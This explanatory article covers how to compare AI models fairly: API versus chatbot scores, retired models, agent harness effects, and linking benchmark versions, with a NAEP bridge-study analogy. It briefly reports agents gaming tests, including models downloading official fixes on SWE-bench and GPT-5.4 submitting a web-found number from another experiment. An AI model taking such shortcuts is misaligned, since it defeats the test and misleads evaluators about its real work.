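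Hosting faults also tend to affect new models more. When Epoch AI tested providers, they were noticeably worse at serving GLM-4.6, then a recent model, than the established Qwen3. An evaluator who tests a model in its first week may therefore underestimate its advantage over an older one. If the score rises a few months later, the provider may have fixed its software without any change to the model. Evaluators can check a provider by trying to reproduce a score published by the model's developer.

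### API scores and chatbot scores

Most people use these models through a chatbot such as ChatGPT, where the provider adds its own instructions, settings and other software. *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces* (Wang, Baumann and colleagues, 2026) tested how well API scores predict chatbot scores by comparing seven systems from ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini on nine benchmarks. The benchmarks covered general ability, social bias, factual knowledge and sycophancy, the tendency to side with the user.

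The researchers sent the same prompts to each chatbot and its closest matching API model, and ran every query five times. In each trial, they sent the question to all the systems within seconds, so that no model update could happen in between. Every chatbot query started in a new chat with personalisation off. The researchers disabled tools in ChatGPT and Claude, but could only instruct Gemini not to search the web. They used the same parser and grader for chatbot and API replies.

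API scores were 3.4 points higher than chatbot scores on average, with a standard error of 1.1. The average gap ranged from 1.9 points for Gemini 3 Flash Thinking to 4.6 for GPT 5.4 Thinking. Some individual gaps were much larger, such as on the sycophancy test, where Claude Haiku 4.5 scored 28.4 points higher through the API. The chatbots were also slightly less consistent. Two runs on the same item were either both right or both wrong 94.8% of the time in the chatbots, compared with 96.9% through the API.

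Wang and colleagues also ranked the seven systems by API score and by chatbot score on each benchmark, and measured how well the rankings agreed with Spearman's correlation, ρ. Ignoring ties,

ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / [n(n² − 1)]

where d is the difference between a system's two ranks and n is the number of systems. Identical rankings give 1, and unrelated rankings give about 0. The mean over the nine benchmarks was 0.52. For seven systems, this corresponds to a typical shift of about two places.

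Much of the disagreement arose where the systems had similar scores. On MMLU, where scores ran from about 92% to 96%, the correlation was only 0.11. On AA-Omniscience, a test of factual knowledge, scores ran from about 12% to 63% and the correlation was 0.96. Chatbot rankings can therefore match API rankings when the systems' scores differ widely. When scores are close, noise alone could cause some of the changes in rank.

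Using the chatbot instead of the API could also reverse the apparent direction of progress, as on BBQ, the social bias benchmark.

| BBQ score (%) | API | Chatbot | Difference, chatbot minus API |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT 5.3 Instant | 91.5 | 93.9 | +2.4 |
| GPT 5.4 Thinking | 92.8 | 90.8 | −2.0 |
| Change from 5.3 to 5.4 | +1.3 | −3.1 | |

The interaction is 4.4 points, larger than the change between the two systems in either column. These differences are small for a sample of 200 questions, so the table is better evidence for the claim that the choice of access can matter than for the claim that GPT 5.4 became more biased in ChatGPT.

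Wang and colleagues found a 4.6-point gap between API and chatbot scores for GPT 5.4 Thinking, about the same as the average difference of 4.5 points between GPT 5.3 and GPT 5.4 through the API. They conclude that switching from the API to the chatbot can lower performance as much as going back a version.

The two averages, however, measure different things. The 4.5 points are a mean absolute difference, which counts both gains and losses as positive, so GPT 5.4's net improvement may have been smaller. The 4.6 points are a net difference, in which benchmarks where the chatbot did better partly offset those where it did worse. The version difference also has a standard error of 1.6 points. The comparison therefore supports the claim that the two effects are similar in size, but doesn't establish which is larger.

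The cause of the gap is unclear, partly because the researchers couldn't confirm that each chatbot and API used exactly the same model. They tried to reproduce the chatbots' behaviour by adding publicly circulated versions of the hidden system prompts to API requests. This made the APIs' answers about as inconsistent as the chatbots', but barely changed the mean absolute accuracy gap, which went from 6.5 to 6.4 points across 45 pairs of systems and benchmarks.

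The study also tested different temperature and reasoning settings on two benchmarks. Temperature had no significant effect on accuracy, which is somewhat reassuring for evaluators who can no longer set it. Reasoning effort had a significant effect only for GPT 5.4 on HellaSwag, where scores varied by 2.2 points. An evaluator who wants to track what chatbot users receive therefore has to test the chatbot itself, but automated browser queries are slow and providers' terms may forbid them.

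### When the old model is retired

Providers also eventually shut down old models. Requests to Claude Opus 4.1 have returned an error since August 5, 2026, one year after the date in its API name. OpenAI plans to shut down GPT-5 and o3 on December 11, 2026, followed by GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 on January 14, 2027.

The two GPT-4 snapshots from the 2023 dispute are no longer available. A user's list in *Deprecation notice*, a thread on OpenAI's forum, gives March 26, 2026 as the shutdown date for the March snapshot and October 23, 2026 for the June one. The GPT 5.3 model that Wang and colleagues tested through the API became unavailable on August 10, a month before their study appeared, so nobody can now repeat that part of the experiment through OpenAI's standard API.

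After the old model is retired, S(old, old p) is usually still available as a published score, but no one can measure S(old, new p), so the crossed comparison stays incomplete unless someone ran the old model under the new protocol before then. If the new model accepts the old request, the evaluator can still calculate the change under the old protocol. Otherwise, the evaluator can calculate only the mixed change, from the old model under the old protocol to the new model under the new one.

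With the invented scores from the first section, the old model scored 60 under the old protocol and the new model scored 81 under the new one. Let e be the effect that the new protocol would have had on the old model. The change between the models under the new protocol is then

81 − (60 + e) = 21 − e

If results from similar models put e between −5 and +10, the change lies between 11 and 26 points. This range assumes that the retired model would have responded like the others, but protocol effects often differ between models. An anchor model that is still available can help estimate e.

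The product migration that Tripathi and colleagues described has no score for GPT-4-32k with the rewritten prompts. Outside researchers can no longer get one through OpenAI's standard API, because the forum list gives June 6, 2025 as the model's shutdown date.

An evaluator can still rescore a retired model's stored replies but can't use them to determine what the model would have written with a different prompt or tool.

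Providers also retire tools that a test protocol may depend on. OpenAI set a November 30, 2026 shutdown date for its Evals API, which developers used to run tests, and for reusable prompts stored on its platform. It advised developers to move their tests to another tool and their prompts into their own code. From January 6, 2027, even active customers of its self-serve fine-tuning service will be unable to start new training jobs, which removes one way to give closed models equal practice before a test.

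Retired models may become available again. Anthropic acknowledges that retiring models takes away researchers' access for comparative studies, but it has committed to preserving its models' weights and hopes to make past models public again. OpenAI says some developers may be able to pay for dedicated capacity after a shutdown. Open-weight models avoid the problem as long as someone keeps the weights and can run the old software, although changing hosting companies can still affect scores.

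The notice period before a closed model is retired is the last reliable chance to run it for a comparison. OpenAI normally gives at least six months' notice for generally available models, and Anthropic gives at least 60 days. In that time, an evaluator can run the old model several times under the current protocol and save every request, setting and reply. Claude Opus 4.5 is the next Claude model scheduled for retirement, on January 22, 2027.

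## Agent harnesses

Most of the tests described so far send a model one request and score one reply. An agent test may need a hundred requests to finish a single task, and the harness controls what goes into each request and what happens to each reply. The harness can therefore favor one model over another at many more points than an answer parser can.

### How a harness turns text into actions

Suppose an agent has to rerun the code behind a scientific paper and report a number from one of the figures. The model can only request actions in text, such as opening a file or running a program, and the harness has to perform them. The harness sends the model the task, descriptions of the available tools and the history so far. It reads the reply, carries out the requested action if its rules allow it, adds the output or error message to the history, and calls the model again. The loop ends when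 the model submits an answer or the harness reaches a limit on steps, time or tokens.

Wang, Zhao and Ding (2026), in *MedicalHarness*, a study of agents on medical tasks, define a harness as three procedures, C, U and T. At each step,

c = C(s), a ~ π(c), (o, s′) ~ U(s, a)

- s is the current state, including the history, the files and the remaining budget.
- C builds the context c, which is everything the model sees at this step.
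- π is the model, and a is the response it generates from the context.
- U carries out the action, collects the result o and updates the state to s′.
- T decides whether to stop.

Swapping the model changes only π, while swapping the harness changes C, U and T. With a different harness, the model may see different text, have different actions available and run out of time at a different point.

Early harnesses looked for the action in free text. In a common design called ReAct, the model writes its reasoning, then the name of a tool and the tool's input, and the harness searches the reply for them. This search can fail in the same ways as answer parsing, as it did for GPT-4's March 2023 snapshot.

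With native tool calling, the harness describes each tool to the API in a fixed data format, and the API returns a structured request containing the tool's name and arguments, so the harness no longer has to search for them in prose. But the model still generates tokens, and some software has to turn them into the structured request. If that software is written for a different format from the one the model produces, the agent cannot act. *DCAS* (2026) reports that a fine-tuned model, SWE-Lego-Qwen3-32B, scored 8.4% on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 bug-fixing tasks, in the open-source harness OpenCode. In most attempts, OpenCode's parser could not read any of the model's actions.

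A harness can also reject a call that it parses correctly. Wang, Zhao and Ding hid the tools behind a search function, so the model had to find a tool and then run it through a general command. Qwen3.6-35B-A3B found the tools but called them directly by name instead of using the command, and the harness rejected such calls in 95 of 96 attempts at clinical calculations. The model's score didn't change, but its token use tripled. With a tight token limit, this mismatch could have lowered the score.

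Harnesses also differ in how much text they send and how they manage the history. *What Does a Harness Buy?* (Liu and Han, 2026) measured the instructions and tool descriptions sent with every request. It found about 800 tokens in mini-SWE-agent, which offers a single command-line tool and never shortens the history, and 16,600 in Claude Code, which summarises the history when it gets too long.

The effect of summaries depends on the task. Wang, Zhao and Ding switched them off in their own experimental harness, which had an input limit of about 65,000 tokens. The history then exceeded that limit in 67 of Qwen3.6's 72 attempts at browser tasks. The model's average score on those tasks fell from 0.44 to 0.05, but its score on clinical calculations hardly changed.

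### CORE-Bench in two harnesses

CORE-Bench tests whether an agent can reproduce the results of published papers. At its hardest level, which has 45 tasks, the agent receives a paper's code and data and has to install the software, run the code and answer questions about the output. The Holistic Agent Leaderboard (HAL), a Princeton project, built a harness called CORE-Agent to compare models under the same conditions. In late 2025, Claude Opus 4.5 scored 42% with this harness, lower than the older Opus 4.1, which scored 51%.

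The researcher Nicholas Carlini then ran the benchmark with Claude Code, and Opus 4.5 scored 78%. HAL's team confirmed the result and described the episode in *CORE-Bench is solved (using Opus 4.5 with Claude Code)*. The *CORE-Bench Hard* leaderboard gives the exact scores.

| CORE-Bench Hard (%) | CORE-Agent | Claude Code | Effect of Claude Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 4 | 33.3 | 46.7 | +13.3 |
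| Sonnet 4.5 | 44.4 | 62.2 | +17.8 |
| Opus 4.1 | 51.1 | 42.2 | −8.9 |
| Opus 4.5 | 42.2 | 77.8 | +35.6 |
| Change from Opus 4.1 to Opus 4.5 | −8.9 | +35.6 | |

The newer Opus scores 9 points lower than the older one in CORE-Agent and 36 points higher in Claude Code. Changing the harness therefore shifts the difference between the two models by 44 points, or 20 of the 45 tasks.

The 36-point gain is more reliable than the 9-point loss. The loss amounts to four tasks, and its standard error is about 10 points if the two runs are independent, so it could easily be noise. It also depends on the reasoning setting, since the leaderboard's best result at high reasoning is 42.2% for both Opus models. The gain amounts to 16 tasks and is nearly four times its standard error, so chance is unlikely to explain it, even though each score comes from a single run.

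Opus 4.5's score later rose from 78% to 95% because of corrections to the benchmark, not the harness. Carlini had noticed that the grader rejected some correct answers, for example because of tiny rounding differences. HAL's team checked Opus 4.5's answers by hand and marked eight affected tasks as correct. They also removed one task because its dataset was no longer online. Two failures remained among the other 44 tasks.

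Comparing the final 95.5% with Opus 4.1's published 51.1% would therefore combine three changes:

−8.9 (harness) + 35.6 (model) + 17.7 (grading) = 44.4 points

The harness figure measures the effect of Claude Code on Opus 4.1, and the grading figure measures the effect of the corrections on Opus 4.5. The corrections would probably have helped older models less. The best accuracy was around 20% when the researchers built the benchmark, and many of the grading faults appeared only once agents were good enough to solve tasks in ways the researchers had not expected.

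HAL's team was unsure why the harness mattered so much. They suggested that Anthropic may have tuned the Claude 4.5 models to work well with Claude Code, or that CORE-Agent's detailed instructions may have helped weaker models but held back stronger ones. Neither explanation fits Sonnet 4's result well, because it is an older and weaker model that also did better in Claude Code. However, its gain was only six tasks, and its CORE-Agent run used a high reasoning setting that the leaderboard doesn't list for its Claude Code run.

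### The follow-up on revised tasks

*Life After Benchmark Saturation* (Nadgir, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) revised CORE-Bench and tested newer models in several harnesses. It removed 16 tasks, edited 15 and added 10, which left 39. Some of the original tasks had wrong reference answers, and in others an agent could read the answer from an existing file without running the code. The table includes the reasoning settings because they differed between harnesses.

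| Revised CORE-Bench (%) | CORE-Agent | OpenCode | Developer's own harness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.5 | 82.1 (off) | 82.1 (on) | 89.7 (on), Claude Code |
| Opus 4.6 | 100 (off) | 82.1 (off) | 92.3 (adaptive), Claude Code |
| GPT-5.4 | 51.3 (medium) | 84.6 (high) | 94.9 (medium), Codex CLI |

In CORE-Agent, Opus 4.6 led GPT-5.4 by nearly 49 points. When each model ran in its developer's own harness, GPT-5.4 led by one task. GPT-5.4's scores in CORE-Agent and Codex CLI, OpenAI's command-line agent, differed by 44 points. It used medium reasoning in both, so that setting can't explain the difference.

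Opus 4.6's perfect score makes it unlikely that CORE-Agent's instructions hold back capable models in general, though they might still hold back some. Opus 4.5's gap between harnesses fell from 36 points on the original tasks to less than 8 on the revised ones, even though it had no reasoning in CORE-Agent this time. The researchers had changed both the tasks and the grading, so the scores alone don't show why the gap narrowed.

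GPT-5.4 failed 19 tasks in CORE-Agent but solved every one of them in at least one other harness, including 17 in Codex CLI at the same reasoning setting. In the logs, it exchanged about 36 messages per task in CORE-Agent, whether it passed or failed, but about 75 per task when it solved the failed tasks in Codex CLI. Nadgir and colleagues take this as a sign that CORE-Agent had cut its work short. On one task, for example, CORE-Agent's output format ended the run before the intended analysis had started.

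Across all models, 14 of CORE-Agent's 26 failures were wrong calculations or answers based on the wrong quantity. Agents in this harness were also more likely to abandon a paper's code when it failed and write their own version. Such rewrites succeeded 68% of the time, compared with 95% for direct fixes to the original code. In CORE-Agent, GPT-5.4 often read its answer from an image of a figure, but it almost never did so in Codex CLI. When the agent had abandoned the original code, reading a figure worked only about half the time.

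In one task, the links to the data pointed to the wrong directory. GPT-5.4 searched the web for the paper's results and submitted a number from a different experiment. Opus 4.6 had the same broken links in the same harness, but it replaced them and solved the task. The broken links were a fault in the test setup, yet they lowered only GPT-5.4's score.

CORE-Agent also had a longer time limit, with five hours per task compared with 45 minutes for the other harnesses. Five of Claude Code's seven failures across the two Opus models were timeouts. In one of these, Opus 4.6 had computed the right answer but had not submitted it. Opus 4.6's 8-point advantage in CORE-Agent may therefore reflect the longer time limit.

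Even the version of a harness can affect a model's score. GPT-5.1's accuracy was about 40% higher in Codex CLI version 0.122 than in version 0.130.0, where the model ran fewer commands and wrote a quarter as many tokens. An evaluator who tested a new model after updating Codex CLI could have mistaken this effect for a difference between the models.

### Models tuned to a harness

Experiments with open models show that training can make a model depend on one harness. *Orchard* (2026) trained software agents on records of work in a single harness. The agents solved 53.5% to 57.9% of tasks in that harness but 19.0% to 28.0% in a different one. *DCAS* compared four fine-tuned models with their base models. Every fine-tuned model did worse in at least one unfamiliar harness, while the base models' scores varied less.

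Training in several harnesses reduces this problem. *OpenForgeRL* (2026) trained two versions of a Qwen model on the same tasks, one in the ZeroClaw harness and the other in ZeroClaw, OpenClaw and Codex.

| ClawEval score (%) | ZeroClaw | OpenClaw | Codex |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 32.5 | 11.4 | 12.2 |
| Trained in ZeroClaw only | 46.0 | 14.7 | 16.8 |
| Trained in all three | 48.5 | 20.9 | 32.5 |

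The model trained only in ZeroClaw improved a little in the other two harnesses, so some of what it learned was general. But it gained 4.6 points in Codex, while the model that had also trained there gained 20.3. If an evaluator had tested the original and the ZeroClaw-trained model only in ZeroClaw, the 13.5-point gain would have greatly overstated the improvement in the other harnesses.

Developers can try to avoid this dependence. DeepSeek's technical report *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) attributes the model's steady performance across harnesses to training data with varied tools and formats.

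Improvements to a harness can also carry over from one model to another. *HarnessCompass* (2026) describes a harness developed automatically with GPT-5.4 that raised Claude Sonnet 4.6's score from 70.0% to 73.8% without further changes. *Dissecting model behavior through agent trajectories* (2026) recommends combining shared and model-specific design. Some features, such as showing the model exactly what an edit changed, help every model family, but the families prefer different tools.

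These studies make it plausible that Anthropic tuned the Claude 4.5 models to Claude Code, but they don't show that it did. If developers generally tuned models this way, we would expect each model to do best in its developer's own harness. *ShellBench* (Koc, Washikar and colleagues, 2026) tested 19 models on 100 everyday assistant tasks, using five harnesses. Several of the researchers, including Koc, maintain OpenClaw, one of the five harnesses, though it ranked only third on average.

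Of the eight OpenAI and Anthropic models, only two did best in their developer's own harness. Claude Fable 5.2 scored 63.0% in Claude Code and 65.3% in the independent harness Hermes. GPT-6 Astra scored 64.7% in Codex and 65.3% in Pi, which is also independent. All five OpenAI models did worst in Claude Code, where GPT-6 Astra scored only 55.4%. On these tasks, avoiding Claude Code made more difference to the OpenAI models' scores than using Codex.

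### Reruns as a yardstick

An agent may try a different command early in a task and end up with a different result, so two runs with the same setup often differ on individual tasks. A difference in results between two harnesses means little unless it is larger than the difference between two such runs.

To make this comparison, Liu and Han ran seven models in Claude Code, mini-SWE-agent and OpenCode on SWE-bench Verified, and repeated some runs with nothing changed. All seven models attempted the 45 hardest tasks, and four also attempted a larger set, in which 445 tasks could count towards the scores. The agents had no internet access, because in early runs with access, the DeepSeek and Qwen models had downloaded the official fix in 71% of their attempts.

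On the 45 hard tasks, a typical rerun changed the outcome of 13% of tasks from pass to fail or the reverse. Swapping the harness also changed 13%, while swapping the model changed 26%. When two harnesses disagreed on a task in both of two runs, the same harness passed both times in 5 cases and the other one passed the second time in 7, which is about what chance would produce.

Most of these changes cancel out, so overall scores move less. On the larger set, Liu and Han compared every pair of harnesses for each of the four models. For eight of the 12 differences, the 90% confidence interval lay entirely within 5 points of zero. Claude Opus 5.5 scored about 2 points higher in Claude Code than in the other two harnesses, but this difference was not statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons.

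Without reruns, Liu and Han might have reported a difference between harnesses that wasn't there. In the first run of DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash on the larger set, all three harnesses scored within 0.2 points of each other. In the second run, mini-SWE-agent scored 3.4 points lower than OpenCode, a statistically significant difference. Over both runs combined, the difference was 1.8 points and not significant.

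A few differences between harnesses were too large to dismiss. Qwen3.8-27B scored 8 to 9 points lower in OpenCode than in the other harnesses, apparently because of the limit on the length of a single response. When a response hit the limit, Claude Code prompted the model to continue, but OpenCode did not. Thirty-four OpenCode attempts ended at the limit, and 33 of them failed. Raising the limit on the affected tasks increased passes from 86 to 99 out of 146. This fits the explanation, but the increase was not statistically significant.

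DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash showed the opposite pattern on the 45 hard tasks, scoring 14 points higher in OpenCode than in mini-SWE-agent. On the larger set, its scores in the two harnesses were less than 2 points apart. The effect of a harness can therefore depend on the choice of tasks, even for one model.

Reruns also show that a small benchmark can often miss real differences. Two runs of the 45 hard tasks disagree on about six of them, so Liu and Han calculate that a test would detect a true difference of 13 points only about half the time. With 445 tasks, it would detect a 5-point difference about 80% of the time.

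*InfoOrgBench* (2026), which tests how well agents organise scattered information, also found that changing the harness affected scores about as much as rerunning the test. Scores for seven of the nine models varied by at most 2.3 points across harnesses. Claude Haiku 4.5 varied the most, by 5.3 points.

### Comparing many models and harnesses

*Harness-Bench* (Yao, Tan and colleagues, 2026) tested ten models in seven harnesses on 274 general work tasks. For nine of the models, scores in the best and worst harnesses differed by 5.0 to 9.5 points. For Qwen3.8-27B, the gap was 39.2 points, from 65.1 in OpenCode to 25.9 in Goose. Each combination ran only once, so some of the smaller gaps may be noise.

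Part of Qwen's problem was that it kept calling a file-reading tool that Goose didn't have. Other models used Goose's command line to read the files instead. But Qwen called the missing tool on only 33 of the 261 tasks the researchers inspected, so this can't be the whole explanation. In other Goose runs, Qwen worked out what to do but kept reconsidering the details and never wrote its plan to a file.

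Qwen3.8-27B performed best with OpenCode in this study but worst with it on Liu and Han's larger set. The response limit alone may explain the reversal, because Yao and colleagues set it to the maximum each model supports.

In a much larger study, *Harbor Adapters and Harbor-Index*, Shi, Lin and colleagues (2026) found that the choice of model matters more on average than the choice of harness. They tested eight models on 54 benchmarks, with three attempts per task. After adjusting for benchmark difficulty, they estimated that the models' effects on the score covered a range of 0.451 on a scale from 0 to 1, which is 5.2 times the range of 0.087 across harnesses.

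This ratio depends on which models and harnesses the researchers chose. The models varied from the small GPT-5-nano to Claude Opus 4.6, which widened the range of results. Each model ran in only two harnesses, its developer's own and a shared one called Terminus-2. Since only GPT models ran in Codex, the data can't show how Codex would affect a Claude model.

### Splitting the variation

To measure how much depends on particular pairings, an evaluator has to run every model in every harness, more than once. Wang, Zhao and Ding did this with five open models, five harnesses and three runs of each combination. They divided each score into five parts:

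y = μ + α + β + γ + ε

- y is the score of one model in one harness on one run, averaged over tasks.
- μ is the average of all scores.
- α is the model's average minus μ.
- β is the harness's average minus μ.
- γ is the interaction, the average score of the pair minus (μ + α + β).
- ε is the difference between this run and the pair's average.

Squaring each of the last four parts and adding up the squares over all runs gives four totals, which add up to the total variation in the scores. Dividing a part's total by that sum gives the share of the variation it accounts for.

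The two Opus models' scores on the original CORE-Bench are a small example. Their four scores average 53.3. Opus 4.5 averages 60.0 over the two harnesses, so its α is 6.7. Claude Code averages 60.0 over the two models, so its β is also 6.7. Adding α and β to the overall average predicts a score of 66.7 for Opus 4.5 in Claude Code. The actual score was 77.8, so γ is 11.1.

With two models and two harnesses, each part has the same size in all four cells and differs only in sign. The shares are proportional to 6.7², 6.7² and 11.1², which gives 21% for the model, 21% for the harness and 58% for the interaction. There were no reruns, so ε is unknown and these shares include some noise.

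Wang, Zhao and Ding's larger experiment gives a different picture.

| Share of variation (%) | Average over four kinds of medical task |
|---|---|
| Model | 58 |
| Harness | 12 |
| Interaction | 12 |
| Reruns | 18 |

The harness and its interaction with the model together account for about a quarter, but the shares vary widely between tasks. When the agent had to find facts in long patient histories, the harness and this interaction accounted for 40%. On complex data workflows, where agents rarely succeeded, reruns accounted for 40% and the model for only 36%.

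Many of the differences between harnesses came from runs that ended without an answer. On clinical calculations and patient histories, the share of tasks the same model answered varied by up to 54 points between harnesses. On questions the model answered in every harness, scores usually varied by only 2 to 6 points. These effects resemble the parsing failures in simpler tests, because the harness often determines whether there is an answer to grade.

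*When Agents Fail* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) measures how often an agent finishes normally separately from how often it succeeds. Some models succeeded most often in one harness but finished normally most often in another.

### How harness effects can be both large and small

Harness effects can be large for individual models and still cancel out on average. On Liu and Han's 45 hard tasks, the average difference between any two harnesses was at most 1.5 points, but differences for individual models ranged from 14 points in one direction to 9 in the other. An average over models is therefore useful for choosing one harness for all of them, but it poorly predicts how changing the harness will affect a comparison between two models.

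The type of harness matters too. Liu and Han tested three widely used products whose developers had fixed many problems, whereas HAL built CORE-Agent for one benchmark when models were much weaker. GPT-5.4's 44-point gap between CORE-Agent and Codex CLI therefore does not contradict gaps of less than 5 points between mature harnesses. However, Qwen3.8-27B's result in Goose shows that an established harness can work poorly with a particular model.

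Percentages from different studies may not measure the same thing. In *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026), the harness explained 0.3% of the variation and the model 2.7%, far less than in the medical study by Wang, Zhao and Ding. But *SWE-Bench Pro V2* analyzed whether each separate attempt succeeded, so its total variation included differences in task difficulty, which explained 32%. Wang, Zhao and Ding averaged over tasks first, which removes that variation and makes every other share larger.

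The harness also looks less important when the models differ widely in ability. Koc and colleagues measured the gap between the best and worst model in each harness, and between the best and worst harness for each model. Across the 18 models that ran in all five harnesses, the median gap was 47.9 points between models and 8.3 between harnesses. Among the five strongest models, the median gap was 7.9 points between models and 9.6 between harnesses.

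Comparing two successive models is usually more like comparing those five than comparing all 18. GPT-6.2 Astra scored 7.9 points lower than its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, in Codex, but 1.2 points higher in Claude Code. The small gain could be noise, and the two models may not do the same amount of reasoning at the same effort label. Still, an evaluator would have reported a clear decline using only Codex and almost no change using only Claude Code.

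## Linking old and new versions of a benchmark

Benchmarks also change. Developers correct answer keys, drop broken tasks and add harder ones, so the same score means something different on the new version than on the old one. To compare models across versions, an evaluator has to measure how the change affected scores. Designers of school tests faced this problem in the 1980s, when a US national reading test produced results that its own officials didn't believe.

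### The 1986 reading anomaly

The National Assessment of Educational Progress (NAEP) is a US government programme that tests samples of pupils to track achievement over time. In 1986, the reading scores of 9- and 17-year-olds were far lower than in 1984. Rothman (1988) reported in *Drop in Scores On Reading Test Baffles Experts* that officials distrusted the drop because 13-year-olds' scores looked normal and other reading tests showed no similar decline.

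The Educational Testing Service (ETS), which ran the assessment, investigated first. In *The NAEP 1985-86 Reading Anomaly*, Beaton, Ferris and colleagues (1988) ruled out errors in sampling and scaling as the cause. They could not rule out changes to the test, and they could not estimate the effect of those changes from the existing data.

*NAEP's 'Anomaly' Blamed on Changes In Test's Design* (Rothman, 1988) reports that a government-appointed panel attributed the decline in reading scores to changes in the test. The 1986 test was given 22 days earlier in the year than the 1984 test and asked more background questions. The panel thought such changes had hurt weaker pupils most, since the gap between low and high scorers had widened. One member, the Harvard reading specialist Jeanne Chall, argued that the decline was real and pointed to the move away from phonics. Edward Haertel, the panel's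 chairman, answered that curricula don't change that fast.

In 1988, ETS gave both the 1984 test and the 1986 test to pupils of that year. Testers call this a bridge study. If the groups taking the two tests are randomly equivalent, any difference in their averages beyond chance comes from the tests:

f = average of 1988 pupils on the 1986 test − average of 1988 pupils on the 1984 test

Subtracting f from the 1986 result estimates what the pupils of 1986 would have scored on the 1984 test. The pupils of 1984 had grown up by then and could not be retested, just as a retired model cannot be. The estimate assumes that changing the test would have affected the pupils of 1986 in the same way as those of 1988.

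Zwick, Beaton and colleagues (1990) reported the results in *The Effect of Changes in the National Assessment*. According to Rothman's summary, *'Anomaly' in 1986 Reading Results Is Reconfirmed* (1990), reading declined slightly at all three ages between 1984 and 1986 and recovered by 1988. The original results showed a much larger drop, probably because the 1986 test placed the 1984 questions in a different context. Chall was therefore right that reading had declined, though only slightly. Officials still withheld the 1986 scores from the trend report because even the bridge study had not fully explained them.

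The 1990 report gave the field the maxim "When measuring change, do not change the measure." It recommended that NAEP use new questions for long-term trends only after they had appeared in two consecutive assessments.

When NAEP updated its procedures in 2004, it preserved the trend by running the old and new versions side by side. The changes included accommodations for pupils with disabilities and for English learners, which the official chapter *Comparison of Bridge and Modified Assessments* describes as a first for this series. Haertel (2016), in *Future of NAEP Long-Term Trend Assessments*, reports that the two sets of results differed by only a few points. NAEP reported both on the existing scale.

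### WorkBench, 2024 and 2026

WorkBench tests whether agents can do office work such as sending emails and booking meetings. Its 690 tasks take place in a simulated workplace with five databases and 26 tools, and the grader checks the final state of the databases. When it was released in March 2024, the best agent, built on GPT-4, completed 43% of the tasks. In *WorkBench Revisited*, Styles and Miller (2026) tested 24 models, and the best, Claude Fable 5, completed 97.7%.

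They had also corrected the benchmark in the meantime. Some prompts didn't match the answer key. Agents that copied the text faithfully failed all ten tasks that asked for an email, because the prompt and the key represented line breaks differently. Tasks that asked who had the most work were impossible, because the search tool returned only five results. The corrections changed the wording or the answer for 56 tasks, or for between 90 and 95 if changes to the data and grading are included.

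To measure the effect, Styles and Miller ran GPT-4 again on both versions.

| Model and version | Tasks completed (%) | Change from the row above |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, old version, published in 2024 | 43 | |
| GPT-4, old version, run again | 49 | +6 |
| GPT-4, corrected version | 57 | +8 |
| Claude Fable 5, corrected version | 97.7 | +40.7 |

The apparent gain from the published scores is 54.7 points. Measured from GPT-4's 57%, the gain is 40.7 points, about three quarters as large. The paper describes completion on the corrected benchmark as having roughly doubled, but it rose by a factor of 1.7 from 57%.

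Styles and Miller attribute the 8-point difference to the benchmark becoming fairer. The difference has a standard error of about 2.7 points if both the runs and the tasks are independent. The tasks are not fully independent, because the developers made ten from each of 69 templates, and one fault can affect all ten. Part of the difference may also come from tasks not counted as corrected, because the new version describes the tools more clearly to the agent on every task.

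Styles and Miller don't explain the first 6 points, which could reflect chance, a different snapshot of GPT-4 or a different way of running the agent. The 2024 harness searched the model's text for tool calls, whereas the 2026 harness uses native tool calling. They write that this change removed the format failures that had dominated the 2024 results, but they don't isolate its effect, which would require running one model with both methods on the same version of the benchmark. They also don't say which method they used when they ran GPT-4 again. If they used native tool calling, the 6 points include any benefit it gave GPT-4. If they kept the old method, some of the remaining 40.7 points may come from native tool calling.

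A comparison within the 2026 results avoids this uncertainty. GPT-4 Turbo, a later variant of GPT-4, completed 61.3% of the corrected tasks with native tool calling, and Fable 5 scored 36.4 points higher under the same protocol. This gap may still overstate progress in ability, because the tasks and answers have been public since 2024 and Styles and Miller say they cannot separate real gains from memorisation.

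### Running anchor models

GPT-4 served as an anchor model here, because it ran on both sides of the change. One anchor can show that a correction matters, but it can't show whether other models would have gained as much. A fuller procedure has five steps:

1. Choose anchors across the ability range. They should include a model near the bottom of the scale, one near the top and several between them, from more than one developer. Open-weight models are useful because they will still be available for the next change.
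2. Keep everything else the same. Each anchor needs the same snapshot, reasoning effort, harness and number of attempts on both versions. If the tasks and the grader have both changed, an extra run with the old tasks and the new grader separates the two effects.
3. Run each anchor on both versions, more than once, and match the results task by task wherever a task appears in both.
4. Calculate each anchor's shift, the average shift and how much the shifts vary.
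5. Check whether any two anchors have swapped places by more than the noise can explain.

Matching tasks in the third step makes the estimate more precise, because tasks that a model passes or fails on both versions add no noise. Suppose the versions share n tasks. A model fails a of them on the old version and passes them on the new one, and does the opposite on b tasks. Its shift and approximate standard error, with one run on each version, are

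shift = (a − b)/n

standard error = √[a + b − (a − b)²/n] / n

With n = 500, a = 50 and b = 10, the shift is 8 points and the standard error is 1.5 points. If the evaluator ignored the matching and compared two scores near 50%, the standard error would be 3.2 points. Reruns are still necessary, because an agent's result on a task can change by chance.

The fourth step produces two different uncertainties. With k anchors, let d be their average shift and s the standard deviation of their shifts. The standard error of the average is s/√k. But an evaluator usually wants to correct the score of a model that did not run on both versions, such as a retired one, and that model's own shift may differ from the average. The standard error for a single further model is therefore larger:

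s × √(1 + 1/k)

This invented example shows four anchors and two possible revisions of a benchmark.

| Anchor's old score (%) | New score after revision 1 | Shift | New score after revision 2 | Shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 37 | +7 | 32 | +2 |
| 45 | 53 | +8 | 50 | +5 |
| 60 | 69 | +9 | 69 | +9 |
| 75 | 83 | +8 | 91 | +16 |

Both revisions raise scores by 8 points on average, so a retired model that scored 50% on the old version would be expected to score 58% on either revision. The 95% range is 55% to 61% for revision 1, but 36% to 80% for revision 2, which is too wide to be useful.

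Stronger models gain more under revision 2, though. A straight line fitted to the four anchors predicts about 57% for the retired model, with a range from 50% to 64%. The prediction works only because the anchors cover the ability range. If all four had scored between 55% and 65%, the evaluator would have seen shifts near 9 points and might have applied them to every model.

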